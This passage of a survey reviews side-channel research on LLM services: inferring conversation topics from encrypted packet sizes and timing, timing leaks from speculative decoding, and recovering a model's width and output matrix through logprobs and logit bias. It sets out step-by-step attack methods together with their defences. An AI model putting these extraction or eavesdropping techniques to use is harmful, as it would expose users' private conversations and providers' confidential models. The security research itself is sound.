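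encrypted size = original size + constant.

Other ciphers work on blocks of, for example, 16 bytes and round the size up to a whole number of blocks, which hides only small differences in length. TLS can therefore work as designed and still reveal the length of every message.

If a service sent each response in one piece, an observer would learn only its total length. A service that streams one token at a time also reveals the length of each token. Take the answer "You should see a doctor." A model might write it as six tokens, with each space belonging to the word after it. If every message carries 100 bytes of overhead, the observer sees the sizes in the last row:

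| Token | You | should | see | a | doctor | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, including the space | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Encrypted size in bytes | 103 | 107 | 104 | 102 | 107 | 101 |

The observer can work out the overhead by using the same service and comparing its responses with the packets that carry them. Subtracting the overhead leaves the list 3, 7, 4, 2, 7, 1. "You should ask a lawyer." produces the same list, so the observer can't tell from the lengths alone what the chatbot wrote, but can rule out most other sentences. Geoff McDonald of Microsoft explained on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2025) that tokens usually have between one and seven characters, and that these attacks depend on that variation in length.

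### Turning lengths back into text

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to translate lists of token lengths into sentences. Millions of grammatical sentences can match the token lengths of one response, so they narrowed the choice by giving the model context from other sentences in the response and training it on the writing style of the chatbot they were attacking.

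The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. The researchers carried it out on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, using both browser and API traffic. It recovers responses, not prompts, but a chatbot's answer usually makes the question fairly obvious.

Providers responded in two ways, one of which was to hide token lengths with random padding, as Weiss and colleagues had recommended. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for developers, announced this defence in a March 2024 blog post, *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. It now adds a string of random length to each streamed token. If the string had between 0 and 9 characters, an observer's advantage in telling a 4-character token from a 7-character one would fall from 1 to 0.3, where 1 is certainty and 0 is chance. The randomness partly averages out over a long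 response, however.

Other providers use batching, which sends several tokens in one packet. In batches of three, the answer about the doctor becomes two numbers, 14 and 10, instead of six, and far more sentences fit those numbers. *SkillWatermark* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that padding and batching have made the original attack ineffective under current conditions.

### Recognising a topic without recovering the words

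An observer may not need the words. A government might only want to know who is asking about a forbidden subject. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, the study behind Microsoft's announcement, tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal that much. They used 28 models from major providers and proceeded as follows:

1. A language model wrote 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal. The researchers sent each phrasing to every target model 100 times.
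2. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, once each.
3. They inserted extra spaces at random so that prompt caches would not distort the timing.
4. They recorded the encrypted responses and kept only the sizes of the messages and the gaps between them.
5. They trained three types of classifier on 80 of the phrasings and tested them on the other 20, repeating this with five random splits.

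Precision is the share of an observer's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of target conversations the observer catches. The table below shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50% on this data. Each figure is for the best of the three classifiers.

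| Model | Sizes only | Timing only | Both | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft Azure) | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 17.7 |
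| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% | 2.2 |

The attack scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models. For most of these, packet size revealed far more than timing. For Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent many tokens at once, timing revealed about as much as size. Batching doesn't explain all the differences between models, because Alibaba sent more tokens per message than Amazon, yet its model was one of the easiest to attack.

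### What 100% precision rests on

The experiment had almost as many conversations about money laundering as about everything else. On a real network the topic would be rare, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the target topic. They report 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall for 17 models, and at 50% recall for eight of those.

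A figure of 100% means only that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test. If the true rate of false alarms is r, the chance of seeing none among n independent questions is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when r = 3/n. Even if the test had used all 11,716 background questions, the true rate could therefore be as high as 3/11,716, or 2.6 false alarms per 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 20% recall, the observer catches 0.2 target conversations for every 10,000 others. The precision could then be as low as

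0.2 / (0.2 + 2.6) ≈ 7%,

and more than nine out of ten alarms would be false.

Each test probably used fewer questions than that. For four models, the published precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. One false alarm among 2,343 questions, a fifth of the background set, would produce the lower figure: 0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) = 10.5%. If "100%" means no false alarms among 2,343 questions, the test is too small to show whether the true precision at 20% recall is close to 100% or as low as 1.5%.

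McDonald and Bar Or caution that the projection extrapolates from the test data to a much more extreme ratio, and that real traffic may differ from theirs. "Conservative interpretation is warranted", they write, although they think the consistency across models suggests a genuine risk. They also say a real observer might do better by collecting more training data, following longer conversations, or waiting for several alarms about the same person. In their own test with 121,111 recorded GPT-4o conversations, the attack kept improving as they added training data.

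The narrow topic, on the other hand, probably made the conversations easier to recognise, since all 100 phrasings ask about the legality of money laundering and the answers are likely to be similar. Someone looking for political dissent would have to recognise a much wider range of conversations. Li and colleagues recorded 30 sessions for each of two astronomy questions, one about planets and one about black holes. With fixed wording, the traffic formed two separate groups on a plot. When a language model rephrased the questions in different conversational styles, the groups overlapped completely. The demonstration was small and used a plot rather than a trained classifier, but it suggests that how a person writes can affect the traffic more than the topic does.

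These caveats don't cast doubt on the leak itself. In a test with equal numbers of target and non-target conversations, catching half the targets with almost no false alarms is an advantage of about 0.5. It remains unclear how useful the leak is to someone searching for a rare topic among a great many conversations.

### Padding, batching and injected packets

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

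- **Random padding** adds text of random length to each message. On Microsoft's Azure service, it lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. It hides sizes but not timing.
- **Batching** five tokens at a time lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%. The user sees the text arrive in larger jumps.
- **Packet injection** mixes fake packets into the stream at random intervals. It lowered the score from 98.1% to 93.3%. Real tokens arrive as quickly as before, but the total traffic typically grows two- to threefold.

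The batching and injection results come from simulations on recorded traffic. Sending tokens in batches of at least five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. Injecting packets reduced a size-only attack's score from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini, but made no real difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The padding result is the closest of the three to a test of a deployed defence, because the researchers recorded real Azure traffic with padding on and off. They judge that the remaining leak is probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the same type of classifier scored only 91.3% against the same model without padding in the main experiment. The unpadded scores from the two experiments therefore differ by more than padding changed the score.

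The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August and Mistral in September. Microsoft fixed it in October for the models it hosts on Azure. OpenAI and Microsoft used random padding much like Cloudflare's. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. All the attack results for the 28 models date from before the fixes.

### Apps that undo the padding

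Padding protects a response only as far as the server that removes it. For example, a company might build a medical chatbot on a provider's API. The provider pads the response it sends to the company's server, which extracts the text and streams it without padding to the patient's browser, one token at a time. Someone on the patient's Wi-Fi sees this second stream.

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed seven common ways of deploying a language model and considered only one fully defended: the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves, which batch and pad their packets to several thousand bytes. Common software for building chatbots offers no padding, so smaller developers would have to write their own. In the survey, only Cloudflare claimed to pad its API. The survey was apparently out of date on OpenAI, which had added padding two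 months before it came out, according to McDonald and Bar Or.

The researchers then tried to identify the topic of conversations in two sets, one medical and one legal. Each set had ten possible topics, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. They used how many tokens arrived together and how long the tokens were.

| Service | Medical, grouping only | Medical, with lengths | Legal, grouping only | Legal, with lengths |
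|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | 73.3% | 98.2% | 54.5% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek API | 72.6% | 93.7% | 53.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 73.0% | 10.1% | 80.7% |
| Chatbot built on a GPT model | 11.2% | 92.0% | 10.5% | 89.2% |

The last two rows show that an app can undo the protection that batching provides. OpenAI's API batched its tokens, which made topics harder to identify. The chatbot built on that API sent them one at a time again, and the accuracy of identifying topics rose to about 90%.

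When Zhang and colleagues simulated padding, the accuracy fell to the level in the table's "grouping only" columns. That level is no better than guessing for the GPT services but still 54% to 73% for DeepSeek, because DeepSeek's models can produce several tokens in one step and the resulting bursts remain visible, as they do with speculative decoding. Adding up to 20% dummy packets lowered the accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. With 50% dummy packets, it fell below 24% for DeepSeek's API but stayed above 82% for the GPT-based chatbot.

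NetEcho also tries to recover whole conversations. The attacker first collects thousands of conversations with the same app and finds those whose traffic most resembles the victim's. A language model then writes a response that fits these examples and the observed token lengths. A second model guesses the user's prompt. The attacker sends the guesses to the app, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's and repeats the process with the best matches.

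The researchers report success for 95% of conversations on average, but they count a recovery as successful if it is at least 50% similar to the original. The examples found in the first step, before the attack has reconstructed anything, already average 69% across the three similarity measures on the medical data and 52% on the legal data. The medical prompts in particular all follow much the same template.

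Letter-by-letter similarity is better evidence. For legal responses, the initial examples scored 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical text. The attack raised this to 0.86 for the GPT-based chatbot, but only to 0.49 for the GPT-4o API. An observer who sees the length of every token can recover much of the wording of formulaic text, but even light batching prevents most of this recovery.

### Agents with recognisable habits

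An AI agent that uses tools produces more distinctive traffic than a chatbot that only writes text. When it generates an image, for example, it may first send a short description, then nothing for a while, then a large file. A web search produces one burst of traffic for the results and another for the summary. Padding each packet does little to hide a long pause or a large download.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) used these patterns to work out which agent someone was using. Its attack, AgentPrint, divides a traffic recording into 1,800 equal time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice. The targets were 50 popular GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users had customised for tasks such as finding research papers or drawing diagrams.

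The classifier identified the right GPT 86.7% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.866, and it fell to 0.848 when the test included GPTs outside the list. These figures include traffic to other websites that the browser contacted during the conversation. With only the traffic to ChatGPT, the F1 scores were 0.824 and 0.812. The researchers made the task easier by writing prompts that triggered each GPT's special functions and by discarding short conversations in which it used no tools. A GPT used for ordinary conversation would be harder to recognise.

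The recordings came from ChatGPT's website, one of the services NetEcho lists as fully defended. If the padding was already in place when they were made, it did not hide which agent a person was using, although AgentPrint agrees that padding and batching largely prevent an eavesdropper from reconstructing text.

They also tried to infer people's jobs from the agents they use, since a programmer and a medical researcher tend to choose different ones. The attack counted as successful if the right occupational group, out of 12, was among its top three guesses. It succeeded for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and for 58.9% across all occupations. With 49 real people the rate was 69.1%, but these participants only reported which agents they preferred. The study did not record their traffic, so it did not test whether a real person's job can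 be inferred from their packets.

### A benchmark with 60,000 conversations

These studies used different data and definitions of success, so their results are hard to compare. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) provides a common dataset of 60,000 conversations with 10 models, plus several thousand runs in which teams of two to five agents worked on a task together. (The number of team runs is 2,838 in the paper's summary but 3,970 in its description of the method.) The observer sees only the size, direction and timing of packets.

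| What the observer infers | Accuracy in the summary | Accuracy in the detailed results | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models is responding | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| Which of 6 types of prompt the user sent | 76.7% | 67.4%, from responses only | 16.7% |
| Which of 10 types of task a team is doing | up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% | 10% |

Some of the information about prompts leaks through the user's encrypted requests. Their median size ranged from 77.5 bytes for one type of prompt to 1,388 for another, and the requests alone gave 51.7% accuracy. Pouryousef and colleagues treat the response-only figure as the fairer test because anyone can make a prompt longer or shorter without changing what it asks for.

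The team runs are more informative about padding. With every size-based feature removed, the observer could still use the order and timing of the agents' calls to the model to identify the task 54.0% or 58.7% of the time, depending on how the agents coordinated. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic, including sizes, was right 66.5% or 78.0% of the time. A classifier trained on one way of coordinating was much less accurate on the other (52% compared with 83%).

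Several features of the benchmark favour the observer:

- The right answer is always on a list that the observer knows in advance. Real users ask about things that are on nobody's list.
- The 60,000 conversations come from only 60 prompts, 10 of each type, which the researchers sent to each model 100 times. The repeats show how much the traffic varies for one prompt, but they say little about how it varies between prompts.
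- All the models were open ones running on the researchers' own server. Commercial services add padding, batching and much busier networks.
- The observer knows where each conversation begins and ends.

Just adding instructions before and after the user's prompt reduced the accuracy of the attack that identifies the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. Accuracy was still 92.2% when the number of candidate models was doubled to 20.

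### Employers as observers

Companies can use the same signals to look for AI tools that employees have installed without approval. Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that such tools have become harder to find as employees have moved from mostly using chatbots in a web browser, which network controls could detect, to using agents that run on their laptops. A company can record the traffic more easily than most outsiders because it controls its own network.

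Network monitoring doesn't show which program on a laptop opened a connection, and it misses models that run on the laptop itself. An agent can also look much like an ordinary program that contacts a server and runs commands. Canale and Soulis built a detector that runs on employees' computers and checks which AI service a program is talking to. In a small test on one computer, it found all 12 artificial agents in most runs and didn't flag similar programs that used no AI. Two simpler rules based on behaviour alone flagged all of the non-AI programs.

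## Speculative decoding: speed that depends on the text

Padding every token to the same length doesn't hide how many tokens arrive at once. If a service uses speculative decoding, that number depends on the text. A faster method guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses together, so passages that are easy to guess arrive faster. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports that speculative decoding makes generation two to five times as fast and that companies such as Google and Cerebras use it.

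### Drafting and checking

A language model normally needs one pass per token, but if it already has candidates for the next few positions, it can check them all in a single pass. Speculative decoding uses this in rounds:

1. A small model drafts the next few tokens, for example four.
2. The large model computes its own probabilities for those positions and the one after them.
3. The server goes through the drafts in order and accepts them until it rejects one.
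4. It discards the rejected draft and everything after it, and takes one token from the large model instead. If it accepts every draft, it adds one token from the large model at the end.

A round therefore produces the accepted drafts plus one more token, which is also how *Mistletoe* (2026), a paper on attacks that slow the technique down, counts them. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about meningitis with "The most common symptoms are fever and a stiff neck." and the server accepts 4, 1 and 3 drafts in successive rounds:

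| Round | Draft | Accepted | Text sent | Tokens sent | Packet size in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most common symptoms | 4 | The most common symptoms are | 5 | 200 |
| 2 | fever, cough and | 1 | fever and | 2 | 140 |
| 3 | a stiff neck, | 3 | a stiff neck. | 4 | 180 |

The large model runs three times instead of 11. The packet sizes are for a server that pads every token to 20 bytes and adds 100 bytes of overhead to each packet. An observer subtracts 100 from each size, divides by 20 and gets 5, 2 and 4 tokens. Subtracting one from each count gives the number of accepted draft tokens. If the server sends every token in its own packet, the same pattern appears as bursts of five, two and four packets with pauses between them.

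### What the proof covers

Let p(x) be the large model's probability for token x, and q(x) the small model's. In the standard method, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias published in 2023, the server accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

Suppose the next token can only be "fever" or "nausea". The large model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the small model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The server accepts a draft of "fever" with probability 0.7/0.9, so "fever" appears with probability 0.9 × 0.7/0.9 = 0.7. It always accepts "nausea" and replaces every rejected "fever" with "nausea", so "nausea" appears with probability 0.1 + (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.3. These are exactly the large model's probabilities.

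The same calculation works for any number of tokens, so drafting leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. The chance of a rejection, 0.2 in the example, is always the total variation distance between the two models' predictions, TV(p, q). That distance changes from one token to the next, and so does the speed of generation, which the proof does not cover.

It also covers only the lossless form of speculative decoding. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) examines six lossy methods, which use looser acceptance rules and can change the model's output.

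### Reading the pace from the network

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) tested whether a passive observer, who only records encrypted packets, could use these variations. They first ran open models on their own server with five techniques that speed up some text more than other text, including speculative decoding. From the delays between packets, a classifier could tell a request for the first 50 numbers in order from a request for 50 random numbers almost every time. It could also tell conversations about medical symptoms from conversations about programming, with an accuracy of 89.5% to 99.8%, depending on the technique, after the simulated user had replied several times.

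Providers don't usually disclose which techniques they use, so the researchers looked for signs of them in commercial models. They compared the time GPT-4 took to produce 100 tokens for easy requests, such as counting to 100, and for hard ones, such as writing a program to recognise prime numbers. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. A preview of its successor was 10% faster on the easy requests than on the hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy ones.

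They then ran the attack on commercial services:

| Service | What the observer inferred | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 API | Which of two prompts the user sent | 94.7% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus API | Which of two prompts the user sent | 100% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 | Medicine or programming | 79% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4o | Medicine or programming | 82% | 50% |
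| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 | Which of ten languages | 49% | 10% |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4o | Which of ten languages | 48% | 10% |

The attack on Claude initially reached only 60%, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Each token came in a wrapper of about 150 bytes, so Carlini and Nasr could estimate how many tokens a packet held from its size and correct the timings. The website attacks also used packet sizes, so their figures don't measure timing alone. The topic test used only 40 questions, each sent 20 times, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise those questions rather than their topics.

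A classifier trained on one day's data also didn't always keep working. Over a month, accuracy stayed high for Claude and declined gradually for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, it stayed high for most of the month and then dropped suddenly to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. An observer would have to keep collecting new training data.

### An observer who can add text

Carlini and Nasr's active observer can also insert text into the user's prompt but still can't read the response. A company might be in this position if it supplies the template for a research tool while the user's text stays on their device.

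This observer can send the secret prompt repeatedly with different additions. In a test on open models, the secret was one of 1,000 known questions. The researchers appended 100 different instructions to it, such as "speak like a pirate when answering", and combined the timings. They identified the question every time with all five techniques.

To extract a secret that isn't on such a list, the researchers looked for a question that only the large model could answer. The prompt contained a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and the added text asked whether its first digit was, say, 7. With one awkward wording, the small model always drafted "no". If the digit was 7, the large model rejected the draft and answered "yes", which delayed the second token by another round. Otherwise, the large model accepted the draft and the second token followed quickly.

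A plain wording of the question revealed the answer only 56.2% of the time, because both models usually answered correctly. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the question repeatedly and kept the versions that worked best. After ten rounds, which cost about 20 cents, the rate was 97.2%, and it was 99.3% with a larger pair of models. The paper's summary mentions phone and credit card numbers, but the test used much shorter numbers, and errors would accumulate over 16 digits. The attack also requires an application that lets an attacker put many questions next to the user's secret.

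### Counting tokens instead of timing them

Wei and colleagues used packet sizes to estimate how many tokens each round produced. In their hypothetical attack, the victim asks a medical chatbot one of 50 questions, such as "What causes shingles?", so a random guess would be right 2% of the time. The observer has already sent each question to the same chatbot up to 30 times and trained a classifier on the traffic.

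They tested four drafting methods at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens.

| Method | Source of the drafts | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Matching passages in a stored collection of text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Phrases the model produced earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
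| EAGLE | The large model's own internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

At a higher temperature, the same question gets more varied answers, so its traffic is harder to recognise. REST was the exception, because its drafts succeeded in a more stable pattern.

Padding every token to the same length removed only part of the signal. At temperature 0.3, accuracy was still about 80% for BiLD and 40% to 50% for LADE. At temperature 1.0, it was about 30% for BiLD and 20% for LADE.

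The observer's advance knowledge of the questions mattered more. When a language model rephrased the 50 questions, the best accuracy was 40% for REST, 20% for BiLD and 18.8% for LADE. In another test, the observer trained on a general list of common diseases, and a guess counted as correct if its symptoms were similar to those of the right disease. Between 23% and 36% of guesses were correct, compared with 6% for random guesses from the list. The pattern reveals something about the subject, but the high accuracy comes mostly from the observer recognising answers it has seen before.

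The EAGLE test is the most realistic, with a cloud vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user. The researchers also tried a timing attack like Carlini and Nasr's, which reached only 14.4% accuracy, and 6.4% when they simulated a busy server. They report the same accuracy for their own attack under both loads, reasoning that load doesn't change packet sizes. But their server sent each token separately, and they treated packets arriving within 55 milliseconds of each other as one round, so delays on a busy server could disrupt their attack too.

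A provider's settings can leak in the same way. LADE has a setting N that limits a round to N − 1 tokens. When the researchers asked the model to repeat the letter A 60 times, almost every draft succeeded, and the size of the largest round revealed N.

### Drafts made from private data

With REST, an ordinary user can learn about the collection that the drafts come from. The server can accept only drafts it found in the collection, so when several tokens arrive together, this shows that the collection contains that phrase.

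Wei and colleagues tried this on a collection of 120,000 conversations. They asked the model for random paragraphs, then for paragraphs made of common English words, and finally for continuations of phrases they had already confirmed. The last approach worked best, recovering 35,000 different sequences in 20 minutes and 200,000 in three hours. These totals include any phrase in the collection, however ordinary, so they don't show how much private information an attacker would get. A name next to a diagnosis would be a serious leak, but an attacker could confirm it only if the model wrote that combination.

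Drafts can also leak private information when the user's device writes them. A phone might draft text using the user's private notes and send the drafts to a large cloud model that can't see the notes. The acceptance rule ensures that the final answer follows the cloud model's distribution, so the answer doesn't depend on the notes. But the cloud still receives the rejected drafts. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) reports a test in which the device held a secret six-digit code. The code never appeared in an answer, but the rejected drafts sent to the cloud included all six digits in 5 of 48 sessions.

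The paper's alternative reverses the roles. The cloud drafts from public information, and the device accepts or replaces each token. The cloud can work out each decision by comparing its draft with the answer, so the decisions reveal nothing beyond the answer. A replacement can still reveal something about the notes, because the device replaces a token only if the notes changed the probabilities.

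### When is a stream secure?

Carlini and Nasr describe the observer's task as a game. The user flips a coin to decide whether to send a message with a certain property, such as asking for medical advice, or one without it. The observer sees when each token arrives, guesses which kind of message the user sent, and wins by being right more than half the time.

*Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, 2025) bases a formal framework on this kind of requirement. The framework uses indistinguishability, a standard idea in cryptography, which here means that encrypted traffic should not let an observer tell which of two possible conversations took place. This is a form of noninterference for a network observer, and it covers packet sizes and timing.

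They then showed that real services that stream their output fail the requirement. In their attack, they inferred the size of each token and whether the server had used an optimisation such as speculative decoding to produce it. They used this to predict private attributes of users of medical and financial applications, with 71% to 92% accuracy on a vLLM service and 50% to 90% on ChatGPT. The 50% result may be no better than guessing, as it would be for an attribute with two equally likely values.

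### What the defences cost

**Sending at fixed intervals** removes the timing signal. The server sends one token at every tick, or an empty message if no token is ready. Carlini and Nasr estimated the added delay and traffic from GPT-4o's response times. A tick every 10 milliseconds adds almost no delay but increases traffic by 50% to 300%. At 80 milliseconds, the extra traffic is under 10%, and each token arrives 4 to 13 milliseconds later on average. An 80-millisecond interval allows only 12.5 tokens a second, so a faster service would need a shorter interval. All messages must also be the same size, and the total length of the response remains visible.

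**Padding and grouping** hide the number of tokens in a round. Wei and colleagues measured both on the 50 medical questions, at temperature 0.8:

| | No defence | Random padding of up to 48 bytes | 20 rounds per packet | Every packet padded to 1,024 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 65.6% | 3.6% | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| BiLD | 49.2% | 4.8% | 11.2% | 2% |
| REST | 100% | 27.2% | 52% | 2% |
| Size of the text sent | 1× | 5.1× to 8.2× | 1× | 230× |

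Only the fixed size reduced all three methods to about the accuracy of guessing. The 230-fold increase counts only the bytes of the tokens. With a 150-byte wrapper around each packet's text, like the one Carlini and Nasr found around Anthropic's tokens, total traffic would grow about 7.6-fold. Grouping adds no bytes, but the user sees new text only every 20 rounds, or once a second if a round takes 50 milliseconds.

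**Drafting without private data** protects the text collection that a method like REST retrieves its drafts from. Wei and colleagues recommend using only public text and removing personal details. They didn't measure how much this would slow generation, which would depend on how often public text predicts the model's answers. Drafts from public text also don't protect the user's question, because they still succeed more often on some answers than on others.

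### Tests of newer commercial services

The clearest later test is NetEcho, from October 2025. Zhang and colleagues could often identify a topic from the grouping of tokens alone on DeepSeek's services, but not on OpenAI's GPT-4o API. On DeepSeek, groups of three tokens often marked the start of a new line or list item, whereas 98% of OpenAI's packets carried exactly two tokens, whatever the text. They note that the OpenAI result conflicts with the earlier ChatGPT results from Soleimani and colleagues, and suggest that OpenAI may have restructured its packets.

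They also ran an open model on vLLM with speculative decoding. From grouping alone, they identified the right medical topic out of ten 76.5% of the time with a speculation setting of three tokens, and 77.7% with six. The weak result at OpenAI therefore probably reflects how that service sent its tokens rather than a general decline in the leak.

There is little evidence about the services of late 2026. Microsoft's Whisper Leak study didn't separate speculative decoding from other causes of variation in size and timing, and the September 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues didn't test commercial services. *Speedbumps*, an October 2026 paper on slowing down speculative decoding, still cites the two 2024 studies, by Carlini and Nasr and by Wei and colleagues, as its evidence that the technique leaks.

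## Token probabilities that disclose the model behind them

The speed of speculative decoding gives an observer indirect evidence about a model's probabilities, but some services return the probabilities directly. They report how likely the model was to choose each token, often along with the most likely alternatives. Some also let customers make particular tokens more or less likely. Both features are documented and the numbers are correct, but they can reveal information about the model's internal design to any paying customer, and most providers keep that design secret.

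### Why a model's scores reveal its width

Just before it predicts a token, a language model has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, the internal vector. The length of this list is the model's width, usually a few thousand. The model multiplies the internal vector h by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries:

scores = W × h.

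Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the internal vector is a single number and the matrix is (1, 2, 3). One prompt produces the internal number 2 and the scores (2, 4, 6). Another produces 5 and the scores (5, 10, 15). The second list is 2.5 times the first. Unrelated scores would almost never be proportional like this, so someone who sees only the scores can infer that each list was computed from a single number.

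If the width is d, the first d lists of scores are normally linearly independent, but every later list is a weighted sum of those d. An observer can therefore collect lists from different prompts until new ones are no longer independent of the earlier ones. A matrix made of these lists has rank at most d, and exactly d if the prompts are varied enough and W has rank d.

Rounding errors make the count inexact, so researchers look at the singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. These values fall sharply after the last true direction. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on six open models and found the width to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 directions at its normal precision.

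### What normalising changes

Services return probabilities rather than scores. The model converts a score zᵢ into a probability by raising e to that power and dividing by the total over all tokens. Most services report the natural logarithm of the result, the log-probability:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σ e^(zⱼ).

Converting scores to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from every score in a list. The scores (2, 4, 6) become (−4.143, −2.143, −0.143), and (5, 10, 15) become (−10.007, −5.007, −0.007). The second list was 2.5 times the first, but after the conversion the lists are no longer multiples of each other. If the observer subtracts each list's average, they become (−2, 0, 2) and (−5, 0, 5), and the second is again 2.5 times the first.

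Normalising the scores removes only their overall level, so (2, 4, 6) and (102, 104, 106) give the same probabilities. This can hide at most one dimension of the model's width, which is in the thousands.

### Getting every score from a service that returns five

OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, with which customers could add up to 100 points to a token's score or subtract up to 100, for example to stop the model from using a certain word. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features:

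1. They sent a prompt and noted the most likely token, which served as a reference.
2. They sent the prompt again with a large bias on four other tokens, which pushed those four into the top five alongside the reference.
3. They compared each token's log-probability with the reference's and subtracted the bias.
4. They repeated this with the next four tokens.

For example, if a token with a bias of 100 comes back at −0.5 and the reference at −93.5, the difference is 93, so the token's original score was 7 points below the reference's. Scoring a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 requests. Finding just the width takes fewer requests, because the observer needs scores for only a few more tokens than the width.

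### What the attack recovered

| OpenAI model | Width | Requests to find the width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
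| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission in advance and confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. Few attacks on commercial services are confirmed this way, since outsiders usually can't check their answers.

For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the matrix W, with a typical error below 0.0007, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix. The paper's text describes this larger attack as successful on all five models, but its results table marks it as not carried out on the last three, to keep their weights secure.

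Even for ada and babbage, the recovered matrix is not exactly the original. In the three-token example, the matrix (1, 2, 3) with an internal number of 2 gives the same scores as the matrix (2, 4, 6) with an internal number of 1, so collecting more outputs would not show which one the model uses. For a larger model, the recovered matrix likewise differs from the real one by an unknown change of internal coordinates.

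The attack reveals nothing about the weights of earlier layers, because the calculation there is not linear. In a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers answer "Probably not" to whether the attack could be extended to a whole model. They saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last matrix. The width is probably more useful to a competitor, since it usually gives some idea of the model's total size.

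A looser form of the same regularity extends beyond the last layer. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) combines a model's scores for many prompts and continuations in one large matrix and finds that a matrix of much lower rank approximates it well. For the open model OLMo-7b, this low-rank structure made it possible to generate a response to one prompt by querying the model only on unrelated nonsense prompts.

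### A parallel estimate for GPT-3.5

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from a GPT-3.5 Turbo model for under $1,000. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650.

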